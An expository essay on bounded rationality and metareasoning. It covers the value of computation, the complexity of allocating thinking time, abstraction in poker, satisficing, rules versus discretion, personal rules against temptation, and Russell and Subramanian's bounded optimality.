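An agent can apply the same reasoning to any piece of thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of this around 1990, building on earlier work by James Matheson and I. J. Good. They treat a computation as an action that changes the agent's beliefs instead of the world. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues to think as well as possible, minus the cost of all that thinking. If the agent must act straight after one computation, this becomes

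E[max U_later(a)] − max U_now(a) − cost

where U_now(a) and U_later(a) are again the earlier and later estimates of what action a is worth. The agent keeps a default action ready, thinks as long as some computation has a positive value, and then acts.

Learning a lot and deciding better are different aims. A computation can be measured by the information it yields or by how much it improves the decision, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that the two measures agree only when decisions are scored in a particular way.

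Looking just one computation ahead is easy, but it can make an agent stop computing too soon. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which option A succeeds half the time, while option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Success is worth 1, and each simulation of B subtracts 0.005. If the first simulation succeeds, B's estimated value rises to 5/9, and if it fails, the agent can still choose A for 1/2. The average is 19/36, or about 0.528, so the simulation improves the decision by 0.028, which is more than the 0.005 it subtracts.

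An agent that looks only one step ahead will then stop. After one success, a single failure would make the options equal again, so no single simulation can give it a reason to switch. It ends up with about 0.523 after costs. If it instead continues until successes and failures differ by two, its decision is worth 0.55 on average. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, which leaves 0.532 after costs. The number of simulations has no fixed limit, and about 1.7% of the time the agent will still be undecided after ten.

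Hay and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses its computations optimally, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing B's true success rate would improve the decision by 1/12, so the agent should run fewer than 17 simulations on average. They also prove that whenever a rule that looks only one step ahead recommends another computation, the optimal method does too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never continues for too long.

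### Choosing what to think about

An agent with several things to think about can't always rank them by assessing each on its own. In another example by Hay and colleagues, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and another either 0.25 or 1.75, each with even odds. The second has the higher average, 1. If these are the only options, learning the first one's value raises the expected result to 1.25. Learning the second one's value changes nothing, because even at 0.25 it would beat the first option's average of 0. If a third option is certain to be worth 1, investigating the first still gives 1.25, but investigating the second now gives 1.375. Adding the third option therefore changes which of the first two the agent should investigate, even though the agent has learned nothing new about them.

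Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, show how hard such choices can be. In one example, a newspaper company has until morning to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. If it has five hours, it should divide them between two cities and save 2.5, but if it has six, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4. Dividing time in this way is NP-complete in general. It becomes easy if each additional hour on a problem brings less improvement than the one before, but many algorithms need some time before they improve anything.

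Their other problems involve uncertain results. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig at all. It has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units, and the gold and copper tests take two each. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This is worth about 2.28, compared with 2.25 for always testing for copper second. Even deciding which test to run first is NP-hard in general. Like planning with noisy observations, choosing a limited number of questions to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard if the answers can be partly random.

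An agent could try to work out how long to spend choosing what to think about, but that is another problem of the same kind. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies a case where both planning and deciding when to stop planning take polynomial time. Even there, deciding when to stop takes considerably more computation than planning, and dividing time optimally between the two leads to an endless series of problems, each requiring more computation than the last.

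A designer can end the series by giving the agent a fixed habit of reconsideration and judging the habit by its average results. This differs from judging each reconsideration by its own consequences, because an agent with the best habit will sometimes stick to a plan it should have dropped. Bratman thought that only a restricted version of this approach was right for reflective people, who can ask whether a habit makes sense in the case before them. He conjectured that the unrestricted version might be more suitable for an artificial planner with limited resources.

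## Which simple rules can stand in for a full policy?

A heuristic is a simple rule that saves computation by ignoring some of the available information. For example, an agent that reviews its plan every 20 steps keeps to that schedule whatever it has seen since the last review. Most heuristics similarly treat many situations alike, which leaves the agent fewer choices to work out, but it does worse when those situations need different actions.

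### Grouping situations

Suppose an agent chooses between a bold and a cautious action ten times, and between actions it either receives a warning or doesn't. It has 1,023 decision points and about 9 × 10^307 policies. If the agent lets its action depend only on how many warnings it has received, from 0 to 9, the decision points form 10 groups, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 policies to compare. If it also assumes that it should act boldly until the warnings reach some number and cautiously from then on, it has only 11 policies to compare.

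To see what grouping costs, suppose the agent reaches one situation with probability 0.1, where action A is better than B by 3, and another with probability 0.02, where B is better than A by 10. If it has to act the same way in both, always choosing A loses 0.02 · 10 = 0.2 on average, and always choosing B loses 0.1 · 3 = 0.3. Merging the two situations therefore costs 0.2. For any two situations that need different actions and don't affect each other, the cost is

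min(p₁ · d₁, p₂ · d₂)

where p is the probability of reaching a situation and d is how much better the right action is there. An agent can safely merge situations if at least one of them is rare or has low stakes.

In *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2014) proved bounds of this kind for games with several players. They merge some of the players' information sets, find an equilibrium of the smaller game, and calculate how much a player could lose by using that equilibrium in the original game. To get the bound, they multiply each merged information set's error by the probability of reaching that set, then add up the results. The error depends on how much the merged situations differ in their payoffs and in the probabilities of chance events.

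Weighting by probability matters a great deal in poker. Some opposing hands lose to a pair of aces but beat a pair of kings. If only the worst case counts, aces and kings are therefore as different as aces and twos. But few opposing hands fall between aces and kings, so the two pairs are similar under a weighted bound.

Kroer and Sandholm tested their bound on a simple poker game in which each player rolls a private die in each of two rounds and, unless someone folds, the higher total wins. After the second roll, a player may have any of 36 pairs of rolls. When these pairs were merged into one or two groups, the bound exceeded the largest payoff in the game, so it guaranteed nothing. With eight groups, it was below the loss from always folding. With eleven, it was zero, because two dice have eleven possible totals and only the total matters after the second roll. These figures cover merging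 at only one level of the game tree, and errors at further levels would add to them.

Gimbert and colleagues note that programs that beat professional poker players rely on grouping, and that groupings with imperfect recall have done better than those with perfect recall. Perfect recall requires a player to carry every distinction it makes now into all later rounds, even when the distinction no longer matters. Forgetting old details lets a player make finer distinctions about the present.

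Good groups are hard to find. An agent that already knew the best policy could put all the points where it should choose A in one group and the rest in another, without losing anything. Without that knowledge, it would face about 3 × 10^1016 ways to divide 1,023 decision points into 10 groups, far more than the number of policies. Kroer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a limited number of groups can meet a given bound, even with a single player and a tree of height two. In some cases, a simple clustering algorithm comes within a factor of two of the best bound for one level of the tree. Diffractor had no principled way to form such groups. In practice, agents mostly have to rely on knowing which features matter, such as the total of two dice.

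### Shorter horizons and longer actions

An agent can also save work by looking only a few steps ahead. It estimates the value of each position it could reach by then, takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again. The agent with ten steps would have to consider 2^19 = 524,288 sequences of actions and observations to look all the way to the end. If it looks three actions ahead, it considers 32 sequences at a time and at most 320 in total.

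When an agent looks only a few steps ahead, its choices depend on its guesses about the value of what comes later. Suppose a project loses 1 unit of value at each of the first four steps and gains 10 at the fifth, for a net gain of 6. An agent that looks three steps ahead and values everything beyond at 0 sees only a loss of 3, so it never starts. It starts if it guesses that the project will be worth more than 3 once three steps are done. Looking further ahead corrects this kind of mistake, but it doesn't help in problems that involve predictors. An agent that has lost the toss in Counterfactual Mugging will find no reason to pay however far ahead it looks, because the benefit comes only in the branch where it won the toss.

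An agent can also make fewer decisions, each covering more time. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed this idea in 1999 for agents that learn from rewards. Each extended action has a set of states where the agent may start it, a rule for acting, and a probability of stopping in each state. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid divided into four rooms, and its extended actions take it to a room's doorways, so it can plan room by room instead of square by square.

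If the agent with ten steps chooses between two extended actions that last five steps each, it decides only at the first and sixth steps. It has 1 + 32 = 33 decision points and about 8.6 billion policies, which a computer that checks a billion per second can compare in about nine seconds. The agent does worse when something it observes partway through an action should have changed its behaviour. Sutton and colleagues proved that it never does worse by interrupting an extended action whenever switching to another has a higher value. But it must keep comparing values during each action, which uses some of the computation it saved.

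### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often stop searching once they find an option that meets their aspiration level, a standard they have set in advance. He called this satisficing. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) gives the example of someone booking a conference hotel. She wants a room for less than 150 dollars, within five miles, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at hotels one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

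How well this works depends on the aspiration level. Suppose the quality of a room is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each inspection costs the equivalent of 2 points:

| Aspiration level | Rooms inspected on average | Average quality | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best aspiration level here is 80, because inspecting one more room would improve on a room of quality 80 by exactly 2 points on average. Aiming a little too low does much less harm than aiming a little too high. But the agent can calculate the best level only if it knows how quality varies. If it doesn't, it can follow Simon's suggestion and raise its aspiration level when good options are easy to find and lower it when they aren't.

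Satisficing can also lead to choices that look foolish. Thorstad points out that the traveller treats a 1-dollar room the same as a 149-dollar one, ignores anything not on her list, and won't let a strength make up for a weakness. She may turn down an excellent 100-dollar room because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one for nearly 150 dollars.

Her list has several goals, and she may have no clear idea how many miles a star is worth. Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann developed a theory called aspiration adaptation for such cases in 1962. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explains how it works for a firm that cares about profit and market share. The firm sets a target for each and finds out whether it can meet both. If it can, it raises the most urgent target by one step, and if it can't meet the new targets, it tries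 raising the next most urgent instead. If it can't meet the original targets, it lowers one of them. It stops when it can meet its targets but can't raise any of them, and it never has to compare a unit of profit with a unit of market share.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory by having participants run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods, knowing roughly which factors affected which others but not by how much. The most successful participant set targets for profit, product quality and brand awareness in every period, and earned over 94% of the profit possible with exact knowledge of the market. Participants who set such targets less often tended to earn less. But the computer told participants which targets were achievable, which a real firm would have to find out for itself. Those who understood the market better may also simply have chosen better targets.

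In a second experiment, participants ran a financial institution that would almost certainly face a rare crisis. Some chose only investments and borrowing, and took on more and more risk as periods passed without a crisis. Others also had to set targets, such as the default rates the institution should be able to survive, and their risk stayed steadier. Selten thinks that setting targets made them realise they had learned nothing new about crises.

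In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that satisficing also describes current AI agents. They can't compute an optimal policy over all possible futures, so they generate a course of action that seems adequate.

### Fixed rules against discretion

A simple rule can do better than case-by-case judgement if other people respond to what they expect the agent to do. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued this for governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it won't pay for flood defences. If people expect it to protect the houses anyway, they will build, and the government will then find it best to pay.

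Their main example concerns inflation. In a simplified version, the government's payoff is

4 · (π − πᵉ) − π²

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Inflation does harm, but unexpected inflation temporarily raises employment. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing π = 2. People foresee this and expect 2, so nobody is surprised and the payoff is −4. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect 0 and the payoff would be 0. But once they expected 0, switching to 2 would bring the government 8 − 4 = 4. People's expectations play the same part here as the driver's prediction in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

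A fixed rule has the disadvantage that it can't react to news. Suppose that after people have formed their expectations, the government learns of a disturbance s, which is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the harm from inflation is now (π − s)². With discretion, the government chooses π = s + 2. The average payoffs are:

| | No disturbance | s = 3 or −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero inflation | 0 | −9 |
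| Discretion | −4 | −4 |
| Inflation always equal to s | 0 | 0 |

Zero inflation is better than discretion as long as the disturbances are smaller than 2. A rule that sets inflation equal to s is best in both columns, but the government must be able to describe s in advance, and people must be able to check that it follows the rule. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a government breaks them. A simple rule may therefore have an advantage even for an agent that could compute a more complicated one.

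### Conventions for breaking ties

When two policies are equally good, an agent only needs all its copies or later selves to follow the same one. For example, someone who always puts their keys in the same drawer knows where to look for them, whichever drawer they chose.

In Dai's game, two numbered copies must choose differently. Two of the four policies earn each copy 10 dollars, and the other two earn nothing. The copies coordinate if they use the same ordered list of all four policies and each takes the first one with the highest value. Any of the 24 orders works, because both copies choose the same policy.

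Bounded agents need a slightly more careful convention, because their estimates may be wrong. If one copy values the two best policies at 10.1 and 9.9 dollars, and the other at 9.9 and 10.1, neither sees a tie, and they pick different policies. They can avoid this by taking the first policy on the list whose estimated value is within 1 dollar of the highest estimate. If every estimate is off by less than 0.50 dollars, both good policies will meet this condition and neither bad one will.

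In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed social conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, as solutions to problems like this one. Each person wants to follow the convention if the others do, although a different one would have worked too. The same preference makes bad conventions hard to leave. In the 10-or-20 case, if the agent is used to picking 10 dollars whichever way the coin lands, it gains nothing by switching for only one side of the coin. The agent should therefore compare the values of whole policies first, and use a convention only to settle ties.

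### Treating one choice as a whole series

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that people overcome temptation with personal rules. Someone who follows such a rule decides whether to do a task today by asking whether to be a person who does it every time.

The agent with present bias counts everything later at half its value. If a task takes effort worth 6 today and brings a benefit worth 10 tomorrow, the agent values it at −6 + 0.5 · 10 = −1 and skips it. But it values each future repetition at 0.5 · (−6 + 10) = 2, because both the effort and the benefit lie in the future. If the agent treats today's choice as also deciding one repetition, doing both is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so one repetition is enough to make it do the task today. An agent that counts later events at 30% of their value needs three repetitions, and one that counts them at 10% needs thirteen.

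But the agent can also plan to skip the task today and start next time, which is worth 2 instead of 1. Bratman raised this objection to Ainslie's account, using the example of a pianist who is offered good wine at dinner every evening before playing and plays worse after drinking it. Drinking tonight doesn't cause the pianist to drink on later evenings. It may be evidence about what will happen then, but Bratman thinks a rational person should choose actions for what they cause.

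Ainslie replies that people predict their own behaviour partly from what they have done before. Someone who gives in tonight becomes less confident of holding out tomorrow, and so has less reason to try. On this account, tonight's choice does affect later ones, through memory. The effect doesn't have to be large. If doing the task today raises the probability of doing it on each of ten later occasions by d, the total value to today's self is −1 + 20d, which is positive whenever d is above 0.05.

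Later selves still need a reason to react to what earlier selves did. Suppose each self does the task only if no earlier self has skipped it. If today's self expects later selves to follow this rule, it does the task, because skipping would lose all the future repetitions. But never doing the task is also stable, because a self that expects all later selves to skip it gains nothing by starting. The rule fails if the selves know which occasion is the last. The last self has no future repetitions to lose, so it skips the task whatever happened before. The self before it foresees this and skips too, and so on back to the first. If there is always a chance r of another occasion, the expected number of further occasions is r/(1 − r), and the rule can hold as long as r is above 1/3.

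An evidential decision theorist can defend personal rules even if today's choice has no effect on later ones, because it is still good evidence about similar choices later. An updateless agent can treat all the occasions as one group and choose one action for the whole group. Defenders of one-boxing and of paying Omega give the same replies, and someone who rejects them there is unlikely to accept them here. Ainslie's case is easier because most people remember their lapses and learn from them.

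A personal rule also depends on how the agent groups situations. Making an exception for its birthday doesn't weaken the rule much, but if the agent can find an equally good excuse on most days, the rule no longer constrains the agent. Ainslie observes that people therefore prefer clear boundaries, such as never drinking, to vague ones, such as drinking moderately. However, someone who sees every exception as the end of the rule may keep to it even when breaking it would do no harm.

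### Deciding how to decide

An agent might try to work out which of the many available rules is best, but that takes time too. Thorstad gives the example of saving for retirement. A person has to decide how much to save, but also which method to use to calculate it, how to choose that method, and how much effort to put into choosing.

In his discussion of this regress in *What is Bounded Rationality?* (1999), Selten argued that an agent with limited time can't truly optimise when it faces an unfamiliar problem. As *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) restates the argument, the agent has to divide its time at each level by solving a problem at the next level up, so the time required adds up to infinity. But the total is finite if the time per level shrinks fast enough. If planning takes an hour and each further level takes a tenth as long as the one below,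 the total is 66 minutes and 40 seconds. However, an agent has no reason to expect the time to shrink this way in an unfamiliar problem.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, accepts the regress but denies that the agent has to go through it. In his example, someone can take 100 dollars or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars otherwise. They could also try to find out whether the number is prime, or buy a book of algorithms first. Each new option raises questions, such as whether the book will help, and these lead to further options. Lipman proves that repeatedly extending the list of options, possibly beyond every finite level, reaches a point where another round adds nothing new. The economist who models the choice needs this complete list, but the agent just takes the option that looks best to it, however poorly it understands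 its options.

This solves Lipman's problem of how to model limited rationality without contradiction. It gives little help in judging whether a rule is good, because an agent with badly mistaken beliefs also chooses what looks best to it. Thorstad adds that these extended problems look less and less like the ones bounded agents face.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) argues that a bounded agent that explicitly optimised under its constraints would have to solve a harder problem than an agent without constraints. The proposed solution is for the agent not to reason about its constraints at all. For example, the agent could run an algorithm whose answer improves with time and use whatever answer it has when the algorithm stops.

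Even a good method will sometimes produce a bad choice, like the traveller's expensive room. In one of Simon's senses, behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make her booking rational. Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Trusting quick reasoning may be sensible most of the time, but here the reasoning was bad and the answer was wrong. He therefore prefers to assess the action, the reasoning behind it and the choice of that reasoning separately. This seems right for heuristics in general, because someone can admit that a rule led to the wrong action today and still have good reason to keep it.

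### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard for judging the whole method at once. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run:

best program = argmax V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over all the programs that fit on machine M, and V is the average utility that the program earns on that machine in a given set of environments E. The time that the program spends thinking already affects V, because the world moves on in the meantime. So the agent doesn't have to choose the best action, or even the best sequence of computations for each decision.

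They illustrate this with a machine that has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the machine then uses its best answer so far. Running only the 7-second procedure gives an average quality of 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.25, which is the highest possible average, so the best program never uses the most accurate procedure.

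Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent, which only has to run its program, but a designer still has to find that program. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, which can hold any of about 2^67,000,000 programs. They know that at least one of these must play best under tournament conditions, but not which one. The designer also has limited time and must decide how to search and for how long, and so faces the same regress.

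Having a designer find the program in advance can still be worthwhile. A designer can use a faster computer, work without a deadline, and spread the computation over many uses. If finding a good program takes as much computation as a million decisions, and the agents that run it make a billion decisions, the search adds only 0.1% to the computation per decision. The designer can also test a program instead of proving that it is the best. But the designer has to know what kinds of environment the agent will meet and how likely each is. An agent that chooses its own program, as in Demski's policy selection, has none of the designer's advantages, because it has to choose early and with very little time.

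Russell and Subramanian show that a designer doesn't always need to know how much time the agent will have. They construct a program that runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In their example, when this program runs on a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines. It still needs a way to decide when to stop, either a signal that the deadline has arrived or an aspiration level for the quality of its answer.

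In their definition, the environment reacts only to what the agent does. One could apply the same standard to environments with predictors, where V would also include the effects of being predicted. The best program might then pay Omega without calculating anything, if its designer thought such games likely enough. The designer would have to decide whose beliefs should count before writing the program.

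Selten rejects this whole approach. For him, bounded rationality is about "non-optimal procedures of finding decisions", and he judges these procedures by how well people can carry them out and what results they get. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for all but simple agents, and they also propose a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. They expect learning to play a large part in finding such programs. In practice, their approach may differ less from Selten's than it seems to, because a designer who improves a program by trial and error and stops when it works well enough is also satisficing.
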